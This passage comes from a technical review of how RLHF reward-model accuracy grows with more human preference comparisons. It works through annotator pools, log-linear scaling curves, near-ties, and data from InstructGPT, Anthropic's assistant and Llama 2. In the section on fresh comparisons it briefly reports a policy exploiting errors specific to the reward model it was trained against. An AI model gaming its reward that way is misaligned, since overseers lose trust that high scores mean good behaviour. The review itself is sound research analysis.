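More labels from the same people can raise accuracy partly by teaching the reward model their individual habits, which don't help it predict anyone else's choices. A developer who tests only on those people's labels will then overestimate the benefit. Adding new annotators should narrow the 2.8-point gap. At the rates from OpenAI's earlier experiments, a developer would need three to six times as many comparisons to gain 2.8 points, so a wider pool of annotators could be valuable. But this experiment didn't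 vary the number of annotators with the number of labels fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the gap ten or a hundred more annotators would close.

The group left out was also very similar to the others, since all had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions. Users may differ more. But contractors OpenAI hired separately, without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened annotators did. They also preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about as often as the screened annotators did.

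### More annotators or more labels from each

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed this choice mathematically. They assume that m annotators, drawn at random from the population of users, each label n comparisons. They then bound how far a reward model's loss on these data can be from its loss over the whole population. The main term in the bound is proportional to the square root of

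W/(mn) + B/m

where W is the average variance of the loss among one annotator's comparisons and B is the variance between annotators' average losses. More labels per annotator reduce only the first term. With m fixed, the error therefore has a floor that no number of labels can remove. For a fixed total of mn labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a newly drawn annotator.

Suppose B is a hundredth of W, and 40 annotators label 1,000 comparisons each. This ratio of B to W is invented, as nobody has published it for InstructGPT. The sum is then 0.000275 W, of which 0.00025 W comes from differences between annotators. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 40 people would reduce the sum by only 8%, while spreading the original 40,000 labels over 400 people would reduce it by 82%.

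The researchers also ran experiments with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length. Their reward model learns features common to all raters, then uses a few comparisons from a new user to weight those features for that user. Its accuracy on 500 new users rose with the number of raters who labelled the training data. The simulated raters could disagree far more than a screened team of contractors, so the benefit of adding raters is probably smaller for a team like OpenAI's.

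Using many annotators has drawbacks. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time. Adding annotators can also make results less accurate if the model estimates something about each annotator separately. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) ranks language models from the verdicts of several judges. When comparisons were few, spreading them over more judges made the ranking worse, because each judge contributed too little data. With many comparisons, more judges always helped. An ordinary reward model avoids this problem because it pools the comparisons from all its annotators.

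### Labelling the same pair twice

Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator because of cost. Later evidence suggests that this was the right choice for training data. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to measure how much each extra vote on an item improves predictions of a panel's judgements. The second extra vote improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 simulated budgets, and the advantage was statistically significant at 14. These results may not apply to comparisons of responses, since the paper studied emotion labels and presents the result as specific to its datasets.

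OpenAI's summary data support the same conclusion. There, a majority vote of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If a label is right with probability p, the number of labels needed to learn a pattern grows roughly as 1/(2p−1)². By that rule, the majority vote is worth about 1.5 single labels but costs as much as three. Repeated labels are useful in test sets, where they show how much annotators disagree and on which prompts.

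### More prompts or more responses per prompt

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, kept the total number of ranked responses fixed and compared 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three and 12,000 with four. They trained policies on the rankings and scored the results with a separate reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a training method that uses the whole ranking, the average scores were 55.2, 55.9 and 57.5. Longer rankings generally gave higher scores in their other settings too.

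The 12,000 rankings of four count as 36,000 independent comparisons under the K−1 rule, against 24,000 for the pairs, so the rankings should have some advantage. But the third and fourth responses came from additional language models, so the longer rankings also had more varied responses. A reward model ranked the responses, so human error did not directly affect the order.

Annotations can be concentrated on too few prompts. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) compares policies trained with the same number of annotations, spread over different numbers of prompts. When a prompt had more than two responses, training used only the best and the worst.

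| Responses per prompt | Share of prompts used | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 59.3% to 59.9% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 60.3% |
| 8 | 1/4 | 60.6% |
| 128 | 1/64 | 51.6% |

The differences among the first three rows are within the margin of error. With 128 responses per prompt, almost all of the improvement disappeared.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, measured reward model accuracy directly. For each prompt they generated N responses, picked the best according to an existing reward model and paired it with a random one of the others. A reward model trained on 2,048 such pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 with N = 2. With a larger N, the winner is more clearly the better response, but few pairs compare middling responses. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10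 points, though this reversal didn't appear with real text.

Finding the best of N responses by knockout tournament takes N−1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. The paper instead gives log2(N), which is the number of rounds, and recommends a large N when human labels are scarce partly for that reason. Annotators who judge two responses at a time would need 30,720 comparisons to produce the 2,048 pairs, almost four times the 8,192 that gave the same accuracy. The recommendation holds only if people can pick the best of 16 much faster than they can make 15 comparisons, which is more plausible for images than for long answers.

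A related trade-off arises in reinforcement learning, where computation is the limited resource. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives that more prompts are better than more responses per prompt when every response takes the same computation. If processing the prompt takes a lot of computation, the best number of responses per prompt grows as the two-thirds power of the relative amount, so eight times the computation justifies four times as many responses. Annotators also have to read each prompt before judging responses, so longer rankings are probably better when prompts are long, but the formula doesn't cover human labels.

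### Choosing which responses to compare

The value of a label also depends on which responses are compared. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators with a reward model. When the two responses in each pair were similar in quality, comparing responses to different prompts produced much better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt.

In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) deliberately made responses more alike and got better results. They generated the responses to each prompt as a tree. The model writes an opening, continues it in two ways, and then continues each of those in two ways, so many of the finished responses share a beginning. Comparing two such responses ties the preference to the part where they differ. They collected about 20,000 comparisons each from trees and from independently written responses, and used each set to train a reward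 model and then a policy.

The policies from the tree data won 74% of comparisons on general conversation, 63% on school mathematics and 58% on dialogue summaries, an average of 65%. GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the policies, so these win rates may partly reflect how well each policy learned GPT-4's preferences. The paper doesn't report the effect on accuracy with human labels. According to its theory, trees work better when the task is diverse and labels are limited, while independent responses work better when the reward model can already infer the quality of one response very precisely from that of a similar one.

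Trees can also reduce how much annotators read per comparison, since they can skip the shared beginning. The average length they had to judge fell by 21%, from 301 to 237, but almost all of the reduction came from conversation and mathematics. The length stayed the same for dialogue summaries.

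## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: a roughly log-linear curve

In April 2022 the AI company Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models for a general assistant in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that accuracy rose roughly log-linearly with the number of comparisons. They also tested whether comparisons of responses from newer policies are more useful than the same number of old ones.

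### Three batches of comparisons

Annotators chatted with a model on topics they chose and picked one of two responses at each turn, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For the red-teaming data, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the reward model learned to score lower.

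| Batch | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | a 52-billion-parameter model trained to behave as if prompted with sample dialogues | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | the best of several responses, usually 16, according to a reward model trained on the base batch | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | policies trained with reinforcement learning and updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

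Most of the accuracy measurements use the first two batches, which contain 140,000 comparisons. About 133,000 are used for training, and the remaining 5%, about 7,000, are held out for testing. If the test comparisons were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because comparisons from one conversation share a topic and an annotator.

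Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the annotator had only the weakest preference. This removed close calls from both the training and test sets, so accuracies should be higher than they would be on all pairs. WebGPT, by contrast, kept even exact ties.

The researchers chose annotators for the quality of their writing in the conversations and didn't filter them by agreement. Early in the project, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. The test set therefore comes largely from the same people as the training data, and InstructGPT's reward models were 2.8 points less accurate on annotators who weren't in their training data.

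### One pass at a fixed learning rate

The paper's main data plot shows test accuracy on the mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons. Each curve shows one reward model's accuracy during a single pass over the training data. A companion plot shows accuracy against model size. Bai and colleagues describe both trends as log-linear, "roughly speaking".

Anthropic kept the learning rate fixed, which avoids the main bias of single-pass curves but means that no point on the curve comes from a finished model. Models trained separately for each amount of data, and ending at a low learning rate, would probably be more accurate at every point. The slope would change only if lowering the learning rate helped more at one end of the curve than at the other.

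Training separate models also lets researchers tune the settings for each amount of data. A learning rate that suits 133,000 comparisons may be too low for 5,000, in which case the single-pass curve starts too low and rises too steeply. All the points on a single-pass curve also come from one training run, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that the result is precise. An unlucky data order could shift or bend the whole curve without making it jagged.

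The models had also already trained on a large set of comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The curves therefore show how much the comparisons from Anthropic's annotators improved models that had some ability to judge text. A model without this earlier training would have had more to learn from the first few thousand comparisons.

### About one point per doubling on helpfulness

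The curves were more regular when the researchers trained on helpfulness comparisons alone. For these they give a rough formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere the paper gives log(64) as about 4.2, so it uses the natural logarithm there. If the formula does too, each doubling of the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage points of accuracy. With base 10, the gain would be less than half as large.

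| | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per doubling of comparisons | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Gain per doubling of model size | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Gain from 13 million to 52 billion parameters | 5.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Accuracy with 52 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons | 71.5% | 71.8% |

The logarithm is probably the natural one, which would put the gain per doubling of data close to the 1.1 points that OpenAI measured on Reddit summaries. The largest model's accuracy would then rise from 68.4% at 10,000 comparisons to 71.5% at 80,000.

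The researchers fitted the formula to help decide whether to invest in more data or in larger models. The coefficient for data is about twice the coefficient for size, so doubling the comparisons improves accuracy as much as making the model 4.4 times as large, whatever the base of the logarithm. This falls between OpenAI's two results, where the equivalent increase in model size was less than 2 times for summaries and about 23 times for web-researched answers. Anthropic's result doesn't settle which of those is typical, but it makes the very small gain from increasing model size in WebGPT look less like a fluke.

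The formula uses the same data slope for every model size, and the paper gives no error bars for its coefficients. The formula describes only the helpfulness curves, so one point per doubling is not an estimate for the mixture in the main plot.

### Where the curves are irregular

When the reward models were trained on the mixture, their accuracy improved less regularly on both the helpfulness and harmlessness test sets. Bai and colleagues think this is because the red-teaming data are a different kind of data. In a separate experiment, they fixed the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the proportion of each kind in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind scored far below 50% on the other. This could happen if, for example, a model that has learned to reward full answers also rewards them when someone is planning a bank robbery.

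Additional helpfulness comparisons can therefore make a reward model worse at judging harmlessness, and the accuracy curve for a mixture depends on the proportions of the two kinds of comparison as well as the total. Larger models were less affected by changes in the balance. Increasing the weight of the red-teaming comparisons in the loss tenfold reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

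The results were least regular on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, on which the researchers trained the same range of models. The learning curves changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, so no simple formula fitted them. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because a model with about 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries, but they didn't test the idea. Stiennon and colleagues had reported a steady gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size on such data, over a range that includes the sharp change. Their average could hide a similar jump, though differences in how the two groups trained their models might also explain the discrepancy.

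### Later measurements on the same comparisons

Anthropic released its comparisons, so other researchers could repeat the measurement by training their own models. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small open model with 125 million parameters on 10% to 50% of the data, going through each subset five times. Ten percent of the combined data is about 17,000 comparisons.

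| Share of the data | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.6% | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| 20% | 65.5% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| 30% | 67.2% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 40% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 67.1% | 65.3% | 62.2% |

As the data grew from 10% to 40% of the total, accuracy rose by 2.3 points per doubling on helpfulness, 2.6 on harmlessness and about 3 on the mixture. These slopes are more than twice the one in Anthropic's formula, probably in large part because the small model had no earlier training on other comparisons. The model was also clearly less accurate on the mixture than on either kind of data alone, which fits Anthropic's finding that small models have difficulty learning both.

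Afzali and colleagues conclude that returns diminish beyond 30% to 40% of the data. But going from 40% to 50% is only a third of a doubling, so even a perfectly log-linear curve would rise by no more than about a point there. Accuracy instead fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. That could be the start of a plateau for a model this small, an effect of training for five passes over the data, or chance, since each result comes from a single training run.

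Their results also favour the natural logarithm in Anthropic's formula. For a 125-million-parameter model with 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 67.3% with the natural logarithm and 70.0% with base 10, and the small model's helpfulness accuracy never exceeded 66.4%. In a second test, on models from 500 million to 7 billion parameters, helpfulness accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.2%, about one point per doubling of size. The formula gives half that slope with the natural logarithm and a fifth of it with base 10.

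*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that 10% to 25% of the same Anthropic dataset, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy that the full dataset gave. A curve that fits this result can still be log-linear to the end. If final accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%, and the remaining 3.5 points are spread over 2 to 3.3 doublings. That is 1.1 to 1.8 points per doubling, at least as much as in Anthropic's formula. A fraction of final accuracy is misleading here because it includes the 50% accuracy that chance alone would give, which makes the later gains look small.

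Their largest models, with 7 billion parameters, gained less from each doubling than models with 350 million or 1 billion, whereas the formula assumes the same gain for every size. If the pattern continues to 52 billion parameters, one point per doubling is too high an estimate for the model Anthropic would have used.

Shen and colleagues also found that many of the pairs contain two very similar responses, many more than in UltraFeedback, a dataset with synthetic labels. Such pairs seem an inefficient use of labels. Selecting dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones, so similarity doesn't fully explain the modest slope. Noisy labels may contribute. When the researchers flipped some labels, predictions from models trained on Anthropic's data moved more quickly towards 50% than those from models trained on most of the other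 datasets. They take this as a sign that Anthropic's original labels were already noisier.

### Why 63% agreement doesn't give a ceiling

Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 pairs from the test set and agreed with the annotators on only about 63%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval is about 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was also unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

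Putting the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators into the formula for the agreement ceiling gives an upper limit of (1 + √0.26)/2, or 75.5%, but this limit may be too low. The formula assumes that both labels come from the same group of people. Researchers and annotators may differ systematically, which would reduce their agreement without making the annotators any harder to predict. If 75.5% were the true limit, the reward model's accuracy would be close to the highest possible, and buying more comparisons would be almost pointless.

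Suppose a share p of annotators and a share q of researchers prefer response A. A random annotator and a random researcher then agree with probability

pq + (1−p)(1−q)

This is a weighted average of p and 1−p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the best possible reward model's accuracy on annotators' labels. That ceiling is therefore at least as high as the agreement rate, as it is within one group. But the agreement rate no longer puts an upper limit on the ceiling. If all annotators made the same choice on every pair, and every researcher disagreed with them on 37% of pairs, agreement would be 63% and a reward model could still reach 100%.

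Estimating an upper limit on reward model accuracy would require the rate at which annotators agree with one another. Bai and colleagues had annotators review each other's conversations, but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Annotators who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to tell apart, and frequent changes to the models kept changing how difficult the comparisons were.

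The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it had learned only from annotators. One would expect this if some of the disagreement between annotators and researchers came from individual mistakes that average out over many comparisons. With 320 pairs, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Pairs of good responses

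Reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses were good. When Bai and colleagues restricted the test set to pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They explain the drop by noting that good responses may differ in subtler ways, that the training data contain few of them, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

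The third reason would lower accuracy even if the reward model scored good responses as reliably as bad ones. If a reward model's predicted probabilities are right, a score gap of 1 means 73% accuracy and a gap of 0.5 means 62%, so halving a typical gap of 1 would lower accuracy by 11 points. The models trained only on helpfulness made predictions very close to the observed rates, so this effect probably accounts for a substantial part of the drop.

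A reward model trained on all three batches was also less accurate on the batches whose responses it gave higher scores. Its accuracy was 74% on test comparisons from the base batch, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from the weekly updated policies. The 7-point drop from the first batch to the last is as large as the gain from about seven doublings of the helpfulness data.

A developer who replaces the test set with each new batch could therefore see accuracy fall while the reward model improves. A fixed test set avoids this but gradually becomes less relevant, because it contains responses that the current policy no longer produces, so developers need both kinds of test set.

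### Fresh comparisons against old ones

The low accuracy on good responses matters because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses with high scores. Bai and colleagues responded by collecting comparisons in a loop. They trained the best policy they could, had annotators compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. Meta later took a similar approach for Llama 2, collecting comparisons in weekly batches.

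Annotators clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained without the online batch. But the new policies were trained using about 20% more comparisons and better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the base batch and another on the same number drawn from all three batches, about 15,000 from each. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with the same settings. Annotators who chatted with both policies clearly preferred the one whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

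The mixture left out about 29,000 old comparisons to make room for newer ones. According to Anthropic's formula, going from 15,000 comparisons to 44,000 of the same kind adds about 1.6 points of accuracy. The newer comparisons evidently helped the policy more than those 1.6 points would have. They contain many more high-quality responses, so the reward model could learn to tell a good response from a slightly better one, which is necessary late in the policy's training.

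Another of the paper's experiments suggests why more old comparisons would not have been a full substitute. The researchers split the data from the first two batches in half, trained a reward model on each half and trained policies against one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, which means the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model's half of the data. More comparisons of the same kind should reduce such errors. But neither half contained many responses as good as the policy's, so both reward models could also make the same mistakes, which this test can't detect and more old comparisons wouldn't fix.

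Afzali and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a reward model trained on existing human comparisons to label a policy's new responses during training. On Anthropic's data, a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's 55.1% of the time, compared with 61.3% when the first reward model had labelled existing pairs of responses instead. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 46.2% and 56.6%, so training on the new responses made the policy worse than the starting model.

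Anthropic's controlled experiment is limited evidence about fresh human comparisons. It measured how much people liked the policies, not how accurate the reward models were. It included only one training run per dataset and no policy trained on a much larger set of base comparisons, such as 88,000. Its mixture also combined two kinds of newer data, and only the online third came from policies updated weekly. The benefit might have come mostly from rejection sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning.

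The batches also differed in ways other than response quality. The prompts used to train each policy came partly from its own comparisons, so the two policies were trained on different prompts. Bai and colleagues think their annotators probably improved during the project, which would make the later labels more accurate. During the online phase, some annotators could also rewrite a response, and the researchers recorded the rewritten version as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of the online batch, but it added human writing that labelling more of the old model's responses would not have supplied.

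## Llama 2: 1.4 million comparisons and no reported plateau

Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had collected for its assistant. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the dataset as it grew and reported in *LLAMA 2* that accuracy "has not yet plateaued". Their data span eight doublings, compared with three each for OpenAI's experiments on summaries and on web-researched answers.

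The paper's tables list accuracies only for the final reward models, so they give only an upper limit on the average gain per doubling. The final helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons. Even if accuracy after the first week's data was 50%, the level of random guessing, eight doublings added 13.2 points, an average of 1.7 points each. If it was 55%, the average was about 1.0, close to the figure from Anthropic's formula.

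### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta first paid people to write example answers. It stopped after 27,540, having noticed that the model's own answers were often as good, and put more of the effort into comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two different versions of the model, following separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. The annotator also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or, for near-ties, "negligibly better/ unsure".

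The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons as Meta added annotators and the annotators became faster. Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 2* explains that vendors often deliver in batches so that a developer can check the labels and adjust which responses to compare. Weekly batches also let Meta collect fresh comparisons before each new round of policy training. The article estimates very roughly that the data cost $8 million to $25 million.

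To measure the effect of more data, Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the comparisons available in successive weeks. They plotted accuracy batch by batch, with GPT-4 and an open reward model from the Open Assistant project for reference. Larger models did better with similar amounts of data. The result is a subset curve, and each point appears to come from a finished model, unlike the points on Anthropic's single-pass curves. But the subsets follow the order of collection, so each later point reflects newer data as well as more data.

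Meta also trained its reward models on 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It started with these while it was still collecting its own, and kept them because they did no visible harm. If the reward models on the plot were trained on the public data from the first week, the curve shows how much Meta's comparisons added to a model that had already learned from the public ones. If they weren't, the first point is probably too low. Meta trained for a single pass with 512 comparisons per update, so 5,561 comparisons allow only about 11 updates of the weights, and the learning rate would still have been warming up during the first five.

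### A steady gain, plotted by week

The table shows how quickly the total number of comparisons doubled. Its last column shows the accuracy of a hypothetical reward model that gains exactly one point per doubling and ends at 63.2%.

| Week | New comparisons | Total | Doublings since week 1 | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 0 | 55.2% |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 2.0 | 57.2% |
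| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 3.2 | 58.5% |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 4.0 | 59.2% |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 5.1 | 60.3% |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 6.1 | 61.3% |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 6.8 | 62.1% |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 7.4 | 62.6% |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 7.7 | 62.9% |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 8.0 | 63.2% |

Plotted against weeks, this perfectly log-linear curve could easily be mistaken for one that is starting to plateau. It rises four points between weeks 1 and 4, then another four over the next ten weeks. In the last four weeks the total number of comparisons grew by 21% to 23% a week, or about 0.3 doublings, so the end of the curve is nearly a straight line with a shallow slope.

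The last batch was 45 times as large as the first, but it increased the total by only 0.28 of a doubling, which adds 0.28 points in the example. A ninth doubling would have taken Meta almost six more weeks at that pace.

A gain of 0.28 points is too small to detect with Meta's test data. The researchers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so the combined helpfulness test set has at most 14,000. If two successive reward models pick different winners on 10% of these, the standard error of the difference is 0.27 points, about as large as the gain. Detecting the gain at two standard errors would take about 51,000 test comparisons. The last four batches together amount to 1.15 doublings of the data, and a gain of 1.15 points would be detectable with 14,000 comparisons, though differences between training runs would add to the error. Meta's statement is therefore believable as a description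 of the last month of data collection, but the final point or two on the curve are almost no evidence for or against it.

The curve could also rise because the reward model is improving only on responses from the newest policy, rather than getting better at judging responses in general. If training on the last batch raised accuracy by four points on that batch's test comparisons and did nothing for the other thirteen batches, accuracy on the combined test set would rise by 4/14, or 0.29 points. Steady log-linear growth predicts the same rise for that week. Accuracy by batch would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper gives only the combined figures.

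The batch sizes also count helpfulness and safety comparisons together. The figure of eight doublings holds for helpfulness alone only if helpfulness comparisons made up about the same share of the first batch as of the total.

### Why accuracy ended near 63%

Meta's helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, below the roughly 71.5% that Anthropic's formula gives for its largest model with 80,000 comparisons, mostly because Meta's test comparisons were harder. The same model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries. Other models also had difficulty with Meta's comparisons. GPT-4, asked simply to choose the better answer, got 58.6% on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety, and the Open Assistant model got about 54% and 53%.

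Accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen response.

| Reward model | Test comparisons | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Near-ties | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
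| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

Every reward model did only a little better than chance on near-ties. If the four ratings had been equally common, the helpfulness model would have averaged 66.0% on helpfulness and the safety model 72.9% on safety. Both actual averages are lower, so the test sets are weighted towards close pairs, especially the safety set.

The helpfulness model was nearly as accurate on safety as the safety model was, but the reverse was not true. This may be because the helpfulness model's training data was half Meta's helpfulness comparisons and half other data, including Meta's safety comparisons, while the safety model's training data was only 10% helpfulness data. Touvron and colleagues trained two models to avoid the conflict between helpfulness and safety that Anthropic had run into.

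On safety, another set of labels helps to explain the average. Annotators marked whether each response was safe.

| Safety comparisons | Share of the dataset | Accuracy of the safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response safe, other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

Weighting these accuracies by their shares gives 64.7%, almost exactly the reported 64.5%. More than half of the safety model's advantage over random guessing therefore comes from the 18% of pairs in which only one response was safe. Meta made those pairs easier by excluding every comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so a model that could only recognise unsafe text would get every pair in that 18% right. On the other 82% of pairs, the safety model was right about 58% of the time.

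None of this shows how close the reward models were to their agreement ceiling. The paper says annotators agreed more often on clear pairs than on close ones, but it gives no agreement rates for the training data. It reports chance-corrected agreement scores between 0.37 and 0.55 for a separate evaluation, in which people compared finished chat models on a seven-point scale, but those scores can't be used in the formula for the ceiling. The 54.7% on helpfulness near-ties could mean that annotators were choosing almost at random, or that they had consistent reasons the model failed to learn. More comparisons would help only in the second case.

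### More near-ties every week

As the policy improved, both responses in a pair were more often good, so annotators found it harder to choose between them. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs rated as near-ties rose sharply, and the share in which one response was rated significantly better fell. Anthropic had found the same difficulty in its later batches, where accuracy was 7 points lower than in the first.

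If 10% of the helpfulness comparisons in the test set moved from "significantly better" to near-ties, the same reward model's accuracy would fall by 2.6 points, a tenth of the difference between 80.7% and 54.7%. On safety, it would fall by 3.9 points.

A fixed test set avoids this drop, but near-ties still flatten the curve. If half the test comparisons were coin flips, more training data could not improve accuracy on that half, so a gain of two points on the other half would raise overall accuracy by only one. Anthropic discarded all comparisons with the weakest preference before measuring accuracy, so a gain of one point per doubling on Meta's test set may represent a larger improvement than the same gain on Anthropic's.

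Near-ties also make weaker training data. By the 1/(2p−1)² rule for noisy labels, a label that is right 55% of the time is worth about a thirty-sixth as much as one that is right 80% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, since a reward model that agrees with annotators on 55% of near-ties may be missing reasons the annotators had. OpenAI found that even low-confidence comparisons of summaries improved accuracy somewhat. Still, if near-ties made up a growing share of each batch, useful information grew by less than 0.28 doublings in the final week.

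Other changes to the data could have raised or lowered the curve. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move to complex ones, and it deliberately collected longer conversations. The average example, meaning a prompt with any earlier dialogue and one response, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), so a comparison in week 14 probably took more reading than one in week 1. But by then the annotators had more practice and there were more of them, which should help a reward model predict other people's choices.

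If the late batches were harder to learn from, the continued rise in accuracy is stronger evidence for collecting more data than the same rise would be with random subsets. If accuracy rose because the new comparisons covered the newest responses, that is evidence for continuing to collect fresh comparisons but not for enlarging an old dataset. The curve therefore supports Meta's decision to keep buying comparisons each week, but it doesn't show what another developer would achieve by doubling a fixed dataset.

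### From accuracy to a better chat model

Touvron and colleagues argue that reward model accuracy matters because it is among the best available proxies for the final chat model's quality. They say that judging a chat model as a whole is an open research problem, while the reward model's task of ranking two responses "has no ambiguity". They conclude that, "everything else being equal", improving the reward model directly improves Llama 2-Chat. Interconnects took this as public confirmation of what people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying privately about the importance of reward models.

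The argument is plausible for a large improvement on relevant responses. A developer who generates many responses and trains on the one with the highest score, as Meta did, will pick better responses if the scores are more often right. The paper also gives some direct evidence that the scores were meaningful, since the average reward rose with the ratings that three annotators gave individual responses on a seven-point scale. Meta also checked its policies with a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign that they had learned to exploit the first.

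But "everything else being equal" did not always hold in Meta's own training. Meta trained the third version of the policy only on responses from the second, and the third version became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems, even though the reward models were improving. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best responses from earlier versions. The choice of training responses caused the problem, so a more accurate reward model might not have prevented it.

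The researchers stress that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for the chat model, but average accuracy can also rise because of other pairs. A reward model could gain a point overall by getting better at near-ties, where either response would have been acceptable, and the policy might hardly change. Progress on pairs where one response was rated significantly better would be more useful, but it may contribute only a small part of the average. Measuring how accuracy affects policy quality requires experiments that change one thing at a time, which researchers have run with simulated annotators.

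### The margin that Llama 3 dropped

Meta used the strength ratings in training as well as in testing. It subtracted a margin m from the score gap in the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In one version, the margin m was 1 for significantly better, 2/3 for better, 1/3 for slightly better and 0 for near-ties. A second version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, which is the same loss as for equal scores without a margin. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores of clearly different responses further apart.

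| Helpfulness test comparisons | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Near-ties | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The small margin raised average accuracy by half a point without any new comparisons. If each doubling of the data adds one point, Meta's last two batches together would have added about as much. But with at most 14,000 test comparisons, half a point is only about two standard errors, and the paper compares single averages. The difference between the two margins is well within the noise. Margins also push the scores towards two extremes, which the researchers say could be a problem for reinforcement learning.

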